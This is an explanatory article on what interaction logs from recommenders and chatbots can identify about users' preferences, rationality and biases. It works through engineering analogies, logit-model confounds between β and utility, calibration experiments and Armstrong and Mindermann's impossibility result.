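# What interaction logs can and cannot reveal about human preferences, biases and susceptibility to influence

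## What does it mean to identify a model, and why is it easier for machines than for people?

Recommender systems choose the videos, products and posts that people see online, and chatbots answer people's messages. Both produce interaction logs, which record what the system showed or said to its users and what they did in response. Engineers fit user models to these logs to describe how a person responds to a system. When they run a user model in place of a person, it serves as a simulator.

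Companies usually build a simulator because they have logs from one system and want to train or test the next. Every system follows a policy, the rule by which it chooses what to show or say, and the policy that produced a log is called the logging policy. Trying a new policy on live users is expensive and exposes them to something nobody has checked, as Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues point out in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026). So the company trains a simulator on old conversations and has the new chatbot talk to it instead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed much the same procedure for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a neural network on the lists of items that past users saw and the items those users chose. Then they give it a list from the new policy, draw a simulated choice, add that choice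 to the user's history and repeat. The result is a forecast of how people's tastes would develop under a recommender that none of them has used.

Whether a log can support such a forecast is a question of identification, which concerns what we could learn from an unlimited amount of the same kind of data. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the concept, Lewbel (2018) credits Philip Wright with recognising the problem in 1915. Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward as if buyers wanted more at higher prices, was really a supply curve. Shifts in demand had traced out how much sellers would offer at each price. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the demand curve.

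A model of a user has more parts that can be confused with one another than a model of a machine does. Suppose a log shows that a streaming service offered a user a documentary and a quiz show, and she played the quiz show. The most obvious explanation is that she prefers quiz shows, so the model needs preferences, often in the form of a reward function that gives each option a numerical value. It also needs a choice model, an assumed formula that turns those values into probabilities of choosing each option, because people don't always pick their favourite. Many choice models include a rationality level, β, for how reliably a person picks the option they value more. She may also have a bias towards playing whatever comes first in the row, or wrongly believe that the documentary lasts three hours. Or her tastes may be changing after a month of being offered quiz shows, in which case the model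 needs preference dynamics, a rule for how preferences change in response to what a person sees and does. Any of these explanations, or many combinations of them, could account for her choice.

### Identification and estimation

Let θ stand for everything in the model that we want to learn from the log. Each value of θ implies a probability for every possible log. θ is identifiable if no two values imply the same probability distribution over logs (that is, if the map from values to distributions is injective). *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives roughly this definition as the one statisticians seem to agree on for models with a fixed set of parameters. Two models that give every possible log the same probability are observationally equivalent, and no log of that kind can distinguish them.

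Lewbel's definition is more general. θ is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with both the model's assumptions and everything that unlimited data of the given type would reveal. Identifiability therefore always depends on the type of data and the assumptions. Lewbel stresses that this holds even for randomised experiments, where analysts routinely assume that participants do not drop out selectively or influence one another.

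Estimation error is a separate and milder problem, because more data reduces it. Suppose users click on a link 30% of the time. The estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after 100 showings and about 0.46 after 10,000. Now suppose users click when they notice the link and want what it offers. They notice it with probability q, and those who notice it want what it offers with probability w. The log determines only the product, qw = 0.3. Values of q = 0.5 and w = 0.6 fit the log exactly as well as q = 0.6 and w = 0.5, however many showings it records.

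The log still limits what the two probabilities can be. Neither can exceed 1, so neither can be below 0.3. This is partial identification, in which data narrow a quantity to a set or an interval rather than a single value. An extra assumption can shrink the interval. If the designers are sure that at least 80% of users notice the link, w must lie between 0.3 and 0.375, which may be all they need to know. However, this narrower interval depends on the 80% assumption being correct.

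A third kind of error arises when the true process is not among the candidate models. *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung's overview of how engineers build models of dynamic systems from data, splits the average squared error of a fitted model into variance and bias. Variance shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, but bias depends on how flexible the set of candidate models is, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Engineers guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they did not use to fit it. This does not help with observational equivalence, because two equivalent models will also score the same on held-out logs from the same logging policy.

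### A mass on a damped spring

The difference between people and machines is easiest to see from a case where identification fails and an engineer can repair it. A mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k, with friction c that grows in proportion to speed. If x is the displacement from rest, x' its velocity, x'' its acceleration and F an outside force, then

m x'' + c x' + k x = F.

Someone pulls the mass down, lets go and films it. No outside force acts, so F = 0, and dividing by m gives

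x'' + (c/m) x' + (k/m) x = 0.

Only the ratios c/m and k/m remain in the equation. They determine how fast the mass swings and how quickly the swinging dies away. A good film is enough to work out both ratios very precisely, but not m, c or k individually. For example, systems with (m, c, k) = (2, 1, 8) and (4, 2, 16) both have ratios of 0.5 and 4, so they follow the same path if they start at the same position and speed. The same is true of any other multiple of those three numbers.

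Then the engineer applies a steady force of 8 and waits for the motion to stop. Velocity and acceleration are now zero, which leaves k x = 8. The softer spring settles at a displacement of 1 and the stiffer one at 0.5. The displacement gives k, and k together with the two ratios gives m and c. The engineer has to know the force, because pushing twice as hard on the stiffer spring would bring both masses to rest in the same place.

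Adding a known mass can also distinguish the systems when nobody can measure the force. Engineers have this problem when they record how a structure vibrates under natural forces, because they recover the shapes of the vibrations but not their scale. López Aenlle, Brincker and colleagues analyse a method of attaching extra mass at chosen points and repeating the test. In the spring example, adding a mass of 2 lowers k/m from 4 to 2 in the lighter system and to about 2.67 in the heavier one, so a second film of free swinging distinguishes them.

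| | m = 2, c = 1, k = 8 | m = 4, c = 2, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| c/m, from free swinging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k/m, from free swinging | 4 | 4 |
| Displacement under a steady force of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| k/m after adding a mass of 2 | 2 | 2.67 |

These repairs were possible because the engineer knew the form of the law, could push on the system at will, could measure or alter one part separately, and could rely on the spring staying the same afterwards. Researchers who study people have less of each advantage, though how much less varies considerably.

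### A law of known form

Newton's mechanics reduced the spring to three unknown numbers before anyone collected data, and it also narrows down the unknowns for robots. In *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to an inexpensive seven-jointed arm. Motion data cannot reveal the mass and inertia of each link separately, only certain combinations of them. The arm's geometry determines which combinations, so the engineers could work out what was unidentifiable before they started. Their full model had 65 parameters, and a reduced version with 39 predicted new motions better in all seven comparisons.

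Mechanics also provided a check beyond how well a model fits the data. A real arm always has positive kinetic energy when its joints move, so a certain matrix computed from the fitted parameters must be positive definite in every pose. Oaki and colleagues tested this in 221,875 poses. Fitted models that predicted similar motor torques could differ sharply on this test, and some implied unstable motion or an arm that accelerates the wrong way when pushed.

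Physical laws are incomplete too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of why simulated and real robots behave differently, lists contact between surfaces as a major cause, along with random effects that are hard to simulate. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that fitted physical parameters often fail to carry over to new situations when the engineers left out the dominant effect, such as the flexing of parts. Even a small omission can matter. Ljung describes a system whose output is its input plus one hundredth of the input cubed, which looks almost linear. For one particular choice of input, the best-fitting linear model responds enormously to slow changes, but the real system does not.

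Still, roboticists argue about corrections to an agreed law, while researchers who study human choice have no such law. Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the formula by which preferences become choices, and learn the rest from the log. They assume less than many earlier simulations, which specified a user's whole psychology by hand, but everything their method infers about preferences depends on that formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that make a stronger assumption, that people act to maximise expected reward over time. Even then, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the simplest choice formulas, the strength of a preference can't be separated from how reliably the person chooses what they prefer.

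### Freedom to push

Control engineers have a precise condition for when data vary enough to identify a model. The quantities that multiply the unknown parameters form a vector w, which for the spring is (x'', x', x). The signal w is persistently exciting if there are a positive number α and a window length T such that the sum of w wᵀ over every window of that length is at least α times the identity matrix. In other words, w must have at least a minimum amount of energy in every direction during every window. *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini et al., 2025) dates the recognition of this condition's importance to the 1970s. The free-swinging mass fails the test. Its law is m x'' + c x' + k x = 0, so w is always at right angles to the vector of unknown parameters, (m, c, k), and that is the one direction the motion never explores.

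An input is called sufficiently rich if it makes the relevant signal persistently exciting. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković distinguish this requirement from identifiability in their field's narrow sense in *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*. In that sense, a model structure is identifiable if no two parameter values yield the same predictor. The experiment must also be informative enough to distinguish different predictors. Engineers choose both the model structure and the experiment, and if either fails its condition, the parameters remain undetermined.

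Parameter estimates can be poor when the data barely distinguish one parameter's effect from another's. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) is about fitting robot simulators to recorded motion, and it begins with a toy system that has two unknowns: how far a push moves it, and how strongly damping resists. In one experiment, the system was pushed steadily, so that push and speed rose and fell together. In the other, strong and weak pushes alternated. Both experiments produced models that reproduced their own data almost down to the noise, but only the alternating push recovered both unknowns accurately. The steady push left large errors in the parameters and predicted a new trajectory poorly. The expected error in the push parameter equals the damping error multiplied by a ratio that measures how closely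 push and speed move together. If that ratio is 0.8, a damping error of 0.1 produces a push error of 0.08, and the two errors offset each other in the model's fit to the data.

On simulated robots, where the true values are known, designing motions to separate the parameters in such pairs lowered the average parameter error from 10.28% to 7.31% of the search range for a four-legged machine with 50 unknowns, and from 3.72% to 1.28% for a humanoid with 68. The gain was smaller on a real humanoid. The model fitted to designed motions cut prediction error on new motions by 14.4% relative to the factory settings, compared with 11.9% for one fitted to ordinary walking motions, and Shin and colleagues report only limited improvement in controlling the robot. *RoboColiseum* (2026) describes a similar method for robot arms, which uses sweeps at constant speed to expose friction and then oscillating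 motions to expose inertia. This limits the confusion between the two but does not guarantee unique values for each link.

Logs of people have a particular weakness on this score, because recommenders and chatbots react to their users. In engineering terms the data come from a closed loop. Consider a thermostat. Let x be the gap between a room's temperature and the target, let a be the share of the gap that would persist after an hour without heating or cooling, and let b be the effect of one unit of heating u:

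next x = a x + b u + noise.

The thermostat sets u = −K x, so the logged temperatures follow

next x = (a − bK) x + noise.

With K = 1, a room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and a room with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3 both carry over 0.4 of the gap each hour, so nobody could tell them apart even from years of records. With a gentler thermostat, K = 0.5, they carry over 0.65 and 0.55. Gevers and colleagues discuss when random disturbances are enough to identify a system inside a loop like this, which depends on how complex the controller is. If the controller is too simple, the engineer must add an outside signal. For the thermostat, a little random heating would be enough.

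A company can do the equivalent by showing some users randomly chosen items. As Lewbel explains, if a coin flip decides who receives a treatment, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes identifies the average effect without any theory of the mind. But that effect is an average over different people. An engineer can push the same spring again from the same position once it comes back to rest, but a company cannot return someone to the state they were in before they read a persuasive message.

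Researchers also cannot try every input. Lewbel gives the example of an experiment whose outcome depends on temperature, where the researcher can learn the response only at temperatures the laboratory can reach, and so not at a million degrees. With human subjects, the limits are often moral. A decent company would not have its chatbot frighten lonely customers to see how they react, so its logs will reveal almost nothing about how such tactics influence people.

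### Measuring the parts separately

Someone who doubts the fitted value of m can unhook the mass and weigh it. This replaces an inference about the whole system with a direct measurement of one part, and one such measurement is enough to solve the spring problem.

A robot's torque cannot always be measured directly. The arm that Oaki and colleagues used had no torque sensors, so they computed torque from motor current, using a catalogue figure and a correction factor of 1.3 that comes with the arm's control software. They never checked the result against a measured torque, and they call the computed torque the least well characterised input to their analysis. Because torque in their model is a weighted sum of the unknown parameters, the same proportional error in every motor would rescale all the parameters together, much as the free-swinging spring leaves the overall scale of m, c and k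 undetermined.

For people, some parts of the model are easier to identify than others. An eye tracker could measure how often users notice the link in the earlier example. If they notice it half the time, then w = 0.6 and the ambiguity is gone. Researchers can ask the woman in the quiz show example how long she thought the documentary was. Preferences are harder to measure, because her answer to a question about what she likes is also behaviour, affected by its own errors and by the wish to look cultured. Researchers need a model of how she answers before they can combine her answer with the clicks. The answer can still help, since its errors may differ from those that distort the clicks, but it measures her preferences much less directly than a scale measures weight.

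### A law that holds when the controller changes

A spring has the same stiffness whoever pushes it. This is why roboticists can estimate parameters from one set of motions and use them to train a policy that moves quite differently. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used test movements on an industrial arm to fit its friction, motor delay and armature (the inertia of the spinning motor) in simulation, and brought the simulated joints to within 2 degrees of the real ones on average. The simulated and real arms also ran identical low-level control code. However, fitted values may be wrong for new motions if they compensate for errors specific to the motions used to fit them. *RoboColiseum* calls its fitted contact and damping values "effective simulation parameters" because they may compensate for errors in the camera, the geometry or the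 starting position.

Some human responses are stable enough for the same approach to work. Economists estimate preferences largely because they expect them to stay the same when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with too little variation for past data to show the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Denmark has not tried this, so the predictions are untested. Rawat and Rust's other example is closer to practice. A model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality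 of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The way drivers trade distance against traffic apparently does not depend much on which app gives them directions.

Chatbot simulators also rely on a stability assumption. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that what a user says next depends only on the conversation so far. This is reasonable, since the user sees the words, and the same words should get the same reply whichever program wrote them. But developers often label each logged conversation by how it turned out, for instance "ended in a purchase", and train the simulator to produce replies that suit the label. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an example with two products. Recommending one leads to a sale 80% of the time, and recommending the other 20%. The logged agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. Suppose a new agent always recommends the better product,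 and customers respond to each product as they did before. The new agent's true success rate is 80%, but a simulator that draws its labels at the logged rate will still give 50%. The error arises because the logged rate depended partly on how often the old agent recommended each product, but the developers treated it as a fact about customers.

Recommenders raise a further difficulty because they may change the very preferences that a model assumes are stable. When a tax changes the price of a car, a forecaster can fairly assume that Danes will go on liking cars about as much as before. But Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that recommender systems affect their users' behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences, so a preference estimate made under one policy may not hold under another. They look for stability instead in preference dynamics, the way people's tastes respond to what they see.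 If those dynamics stay the same, a model of them can carry over to a new policy even though the tastes themselves change. This approach is sensible, but it requires fitting a more complicated model from the same clicks. The model must also work for histories that only the new policy would produce, which are missing from its training data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that logs gathered under many diverse policies will help.

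## Can logs tell how strongly someone wants something from how reliably they choose it?

The most common formula for turning preferences into choices is the logit model, which machine learning researchers usually call Boltzmann rationality. Developers also rely on it when they train chatbots on human ratings. In the earlier example of the quiz show, A, and the documentary, B, let u_A and u_B be what each is worth to the viewer. Under the logit model, she plays the quiz show with probability

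P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))).

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the option she values more almost every time. The formula is easier to read in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B):

log(P(A)/P(B)) = β(u_A − u_B).

Even an unlimited log reveals only the product of β and the utility gap, not either value separately. Similarly, the clicks on the link revealed only the product of the chance that people noticed it and the chance that they wanted it.

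Suppose one viewer, Maya, has β = 1 and values the quiz show 2 units more than the documentary, while another, Tom, has β = 4 and values it only half a unit more. Multiplying β by the difference in value gives 2 for both, so each plays the quiz show 88% of the time. Maya has the stronger preference, but her choices are less sensitive to differences in value. If a new interface adds a countdown and the time pressure sets β to 1 for both viewers, Maya still plays the quiz show 88% of the time, but Tom's rate falls to 62%. A designer with only the old log can't tell which viewer's rate will fall.

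| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 2 | 0.5 |
| β in the old log | 1 | 4 |
| Plays the quiz show, old log | 88% | 88% |
| If time pressure sets β to 1 | 88% | 62% |
| If time pressure halves β | 73% | 73% |

As the last row shows, the ambiguity doesn't affect the forecast if time pressure halves everyone's β, because that halves both products. So the forecast also depends on how the countdown changes people's choices, which can't be learned from the old log because it contains no countdowns.

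*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* models time pressure as a cut in people's cognitive capacity, which forces them to choose by simpler rules. This is similar to lowering β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the option they value more. But lowering a positive β only moves choices closer to 50–50; it can't change which of two options people choose more often. In one experiment discussed in *Stochastic representation decision theory*, the share of people choosing the safer gamble rose from below half to above half as time ran short. This suggests that time pressure can also change what people weigh, such as how much they mind risk.

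### Why more data does not help

The ambiguity is general because, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which is about inferring players' goals from their moves, describes the same ambiguity in games, where a highly rational player with low stakes behaves just like an erratic player with high stakes.

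Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows what this means for data collection. Let Δ be the utility gap and q the probability of choosing A. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how much one choice reveals about β and Δ, is q(1 − q) times

[ Δ²  βΔ ]
[ βΔ  β² ].

The determinant is zero, since Δ²β² − (βΔ)² = 0. The data therefore carry no information about a change that raises β by a tiny percentage and lowers Δ by the same percentage. Even a million more choices between the same two programmes would only scale up the matrix, leaving its determinant at zero.

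The formula is itself an assumption. Its classic justification, which Pitis traces to Luce's 1959 work, is that the relative chances of choosing two options should not depend on what else is available. Pitis shows that with three or more options, a version of this condition leads to the logit form, provided that people choose better options more often. The condition fails when some options are near-duplicates. If ten of eleven equally good replies are paraphrases of one another, the formula gives the other reply only a 9% chance. With just two options, the condition doesn't determine the shape of the curve, so we can convert Maya's log-odds of 2 into a utility gap only by assuming a particular curve.

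Economists write σ, the scale of the noise, where machine learning researchers would write 1/β, and they also interpret the randomness differently. In their model, as Rawat and Rust explain, a person always takes the best option, and her choices look random only because she knows things about the options that the researcher doesn't. Which interpretation is right affects what a company should do. If Maya plays the documentary 12% of the time by mistake, a service that always played the quiz show would help her, but if she plays it when she is in the mood for it, the same service would deprive her of something she wants.

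### What the log does settle

If β is positive and the same for every option, the log reveals the order of a viewer's preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. A viewer who plays the quiz show more than half the time prefers it, however large or small β is. (If β could be negative, she might be reliably picking what she likes less.) If Maya's log-odds are 2 for the quiz show over the documentary and 1 for the documentary over a film, the first gap is twice the second.

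The log gives no unit for these gaps and no zero point. Adding the same amount to the value of every programme doesn't change the probabilities, so we can't learn whether Maya enjoys any of them unless the log also records when she switched the television off. Without a common unit, we can't tell whether she wants the quiz show more than Tom does, which is a problem for any company that wants to prioritise the users who care most.

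β can differ a great deal between people, so assuming that everyone has the same β gives an unreliable unit for comparing how strongly they want things. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known, and the slope of each person's choices gave their β directly. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the person with the lowest slope would be right about 61% of the time and the person with the highest about 94%. If the choices had been about taste, an analyst who assumed a common β would have concluded that the second person cared six times as much as the first. The task was perceptual, though, and β may vary more or less when people choose what to watch.

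Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose Maya's rate drops from 88% to 62% over a year. Her log-odds have fallen from 2 to 0.5, so the product of β and the gap is a quarter of what it was. Quiz shows may have lost most of their appeal for her, which would shrink the gap. Or she may now pick programmes while cooking dinner and choose less carefully, which would lower β without any change in her taste.

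### When reliability depends on the choice

So far we have assumed that each person has a single β, but people choose more reliably in some situations than others. A model that allows for this is more realistic, but it lets us infer less from the log. Xing shows that if every pair of options can have its own β, any set of values that agrees with the majority choice in each pair fits the log perfectly, because we can divide the observed log-odds by whatever gap in value we assumed and call the result β. We can then no longer identify the relative sizes of the gaps. If people also have default tendencies, such as picking whatever comes first, we may not be able to identify even the order of their preferences.

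An even split is especially hard to interpret. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those where the difference is hidden. If raters split evenly between two chatbot answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few raters noticed.

Fitting a single β to such data can also produce the wrong ranking. In an example of Xing's, three options A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. People find it easy to compare B with C but hard to compare A with either. At one of the preference strengths Xing considers, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority picks the better option in each pair. But a model with a single β ranks B first, with a score of about 1.11 against 0.98 for A and 0 for C, because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

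With a common β, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to the log-odds of A over C, but in these data they add up to 2.4, while the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing ran a version of this check on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single score per model could explain about 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and pooling different voters and questions could also cause it. Failing the check shows that one scale is not enough, but not which values of β are right.

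### Setting β by default or by calibration

For a long time, researchers who inferred rewards from behaviour mostly left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022; presented at AAAI 2023) tested whether this did any harm.

The task was to cross a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with a different reward for each of four colours. An algorithm had to infer the rewards from demonstrations of a route, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. The researchers first calibrated β for each kind of feedback by giving simulated people known rewards. Because these rewards fixed the utility gaps, β was the only unknown. Four sets of known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, were enough to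 estimate β with an average error of around 0.05. The algorithm then received five pieces of feedback about rewards it did not know.

When the simulated people chose very noisily, the calibrated β gave much better inferences than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. A wrong β could make the inferences this much worse partly because Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions of the same overall size. If the algorithm could have scaled the rewards up or down, it could have corrected for much of the error in β.

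Overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the best one. Under the true rewards, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β), which is 37% if β is 1 but only 0.7% if β is 5. An algorithm that assumes β = 5 will therefore nearly rule out the true rewards after one ordinary mistake, and favour rewards that make the mistake look like the best choice. Underestimating β mostly leaves the algorithm less certain. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side, though in their simulations a low β still distorted the sizes of the inferred rewards. When the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request, a wrong β could also make its requests less useful.

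They then gave the simulated people biases. A calibrated β helped when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments of a route. A regret of 0 means the inferred rewards lead to the best possible behaviour, and 1 means they lead to behaviour no better than random. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a calibrated β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

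Tuning β did not help with optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied widely between sets of rewards, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not carry over to unknown ones. At some extreme levels of optimism, no set of rewards in the model could reproduce the behaviour well. With severe short-sightedness, the model fitted the behaviour closely and β carried over well, but almost every candidate set of rewards fitted about equally well, so the inferences were still worse than with a perfect model of the bias.

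Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who could see on the screen what each colour was worth. Calibrating β significantly improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), and it helped most when the algorithm could choose which of the two to ask for (p = 0.0001). Participants had to give demonstrations at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they hesitated. They had unlimited time for comparisons and answered them almost perfectly. The same person pursuing the same goal can therefore have a very different β in two interfaces. The researchers could measure this difference only because they had assigned the goal, which a streaming service can't do for its viewers.

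### Later work

Researchers have since made β more flexible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes giving each annotator (a person who rates a chatbot's answers) a separate β as a common way to model differences in reliability. These values can show that one annotator is twice as reliable as another only if both are assumed to have the same underlying preferences. Otherwise, the second annotator may care half as much. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model in which β can vary with the circumstances. Researchers have to fix one part of the function for β in advance, because otherwise they could not distinguish β from the difference in rewards.

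Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. They had a language model estimate how likely it was that a cognitive bias had swayed the choice, and set β lower the more likely this was. They tested the method on training data in which the biased answer was chosen over the correct one three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, models trained with a fixed β answered correctly about 1.7% of the time, and the model trained with the adjusted β did so 67.6% of the time. Fixed values from 0.1 to 1 all did about equally badly, as we would expect if a common β only changes the scale of the rewards.

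The improvement came from two sources outside the choices, the judge's ability to recognise biased reasoning and a small set of labelled examples that Horter and colleagues used to correct the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

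## Can logs separate what people want from their biases and mistaken beliefs?

As long as β is positive, a person's choices at least reveal which of two options they prefer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that if we drop this assumption and allow people to be biased or mistaken in any way, behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of preferences. They also argue that the usual remedy, preferring simpler explanations, does not solve the problem.

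They describe a person with two components, a reward function R (with values between −1 and 1) and a planner p. The planner is a map from reward functions to behaviour, so it contains all of the person's good sense, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If π is a complete account of what she would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's policy π, which specifies how the person would act in every situation. No log could reveal all of π. The observer must infer from π both the reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and the planner p, which turns R into actions and includes the person's biases.

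Suppose a user, Nadia, always plays video A when a streaming service offers her A or B. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

| What Nadia wants | How she chooses | What the service should play |
|---|---|---|
| A | Picks what she wants | A |
| B | Falls for A's brighter thumbnail every time | B |
| Neither more than the other | Plays A out of habit | Either |

Their first theorem generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything Nadia would do. The behaviour of perfectly rational people also leaves some ambiguity about their reward function, but watching them in enough different environments removes part of it.

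This ignorance can lead a system that tries to act on her behalf to serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly by regret, the value a system's policy loses compared with the best policy for the person's true rewards. They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

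Nadia's case shows where the half comes from. Suppose the service chooses for her and plays A a fraction x of the time and B the rest. If A is worth 1 to her and B is worth −1, the average regret per video is 2(1 − x). If the values are reversed, it is 2x. The larger of these is always at least 1, so the lowest average regret the service can guarantee is 1, half the worst possible regret of 2. It achieves this by playing each video equally often and ignoring everything it knows about her choices.

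### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this preference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three odd explanations directly from a person's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the rewards are.
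- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.

All three odd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest planner and reward function that fit her behaviour. A short program can compute π by applying that planner to that reward function, and a few more lines can turn π into any of the three. Each is therefore at most a fixed number of bits, c, longer than the shortest explanation.

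Rawat and Rust give a version of the perfectly rational explanation for people whose choices are partly random. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Maya, who played the quiz show 88% of the time, this gives −0.13 for the quiz show and −2.12 for the documentary. With β = 1, the logit formula turns these rewards back into 88% and 12%. The fit is always perfect because the rewards are just the choice probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

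A separate construction reverses the signs. Given any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

So for any sensible account of Nadia's wants and biases, there is another in which she wants the exact opposite and errs in the opposite way. The second account needs only two extra minus signs, so the lengths of the two accounts also differ by at most c.

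A difference of c bits can still matter. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, so if the reversed account were ten bits longer, its prior probability would be about a thousand times lower than the other account's. But which account is shorter can depend on the programming language, and observing her behaviour would never change the odds between them.

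### What the proof leaves open

The simplicity result depends on the language used to write the programs. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is written as the single character 0 and every rival takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which short programs can apply a planner, reverse a sign, or perform similar operations. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed general definition of "reasonable".

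The proof also covers only one measure of simplicity. In his introduction to Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument, Rohin Shah notes that the argument does not clearly extend to every method machine learning engineers use to keep models simple, though he thinks those methods would probably fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the odd ones, and defend this with arguments they call mostly qualitative. One concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify how large this effect is for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may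 change their minds after hearing an argument. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from errors, despite a very long search.

This shows that a sensible account would be complicated, but not that it would be more complicated than necessary. Human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing a person's real wants and biases. The anchoring argument partly addresses this objection, because a sensible account must specify both the behaviour and which parts of it are errors. But nobody has shown that it is hard to compute which parts are errors from the behaviour.

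The result about reversed signs holds even if the conjecture is false. Physicists could also put two cancelling minus signs into a theory without changing its predictions, and a company that only wants to predict Nadia's clicks under the same conditions can likewise use either account. The reversed signs become harmful when the company uses the reward function on its own and tries to give her more of whatever that function scores highly.

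### Ruling out the absurd explanations

Nobody seriously thinks Nadia always picks what she hates. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. "People are not anti-rational" is a very reasonable one, but we don't learn it from the log. Later researchers start from the same point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, proposes adding behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known.

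How much we can infer from people's choices depends on what we assume about how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do. If we assume only that they eventually do about as well as someone who had always taken the best action, their behaviour in general reveals no more than their favourite action in each situation. If we assume that they choose according to the logit formula, we can bound the error in our estimate of the whole reward function. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) studies populations that mix several types of decision-maker. An analyst with some prior knowledge of how each type chooses can identify the mix from the population's combined choices, but only if the types behave differently enough.

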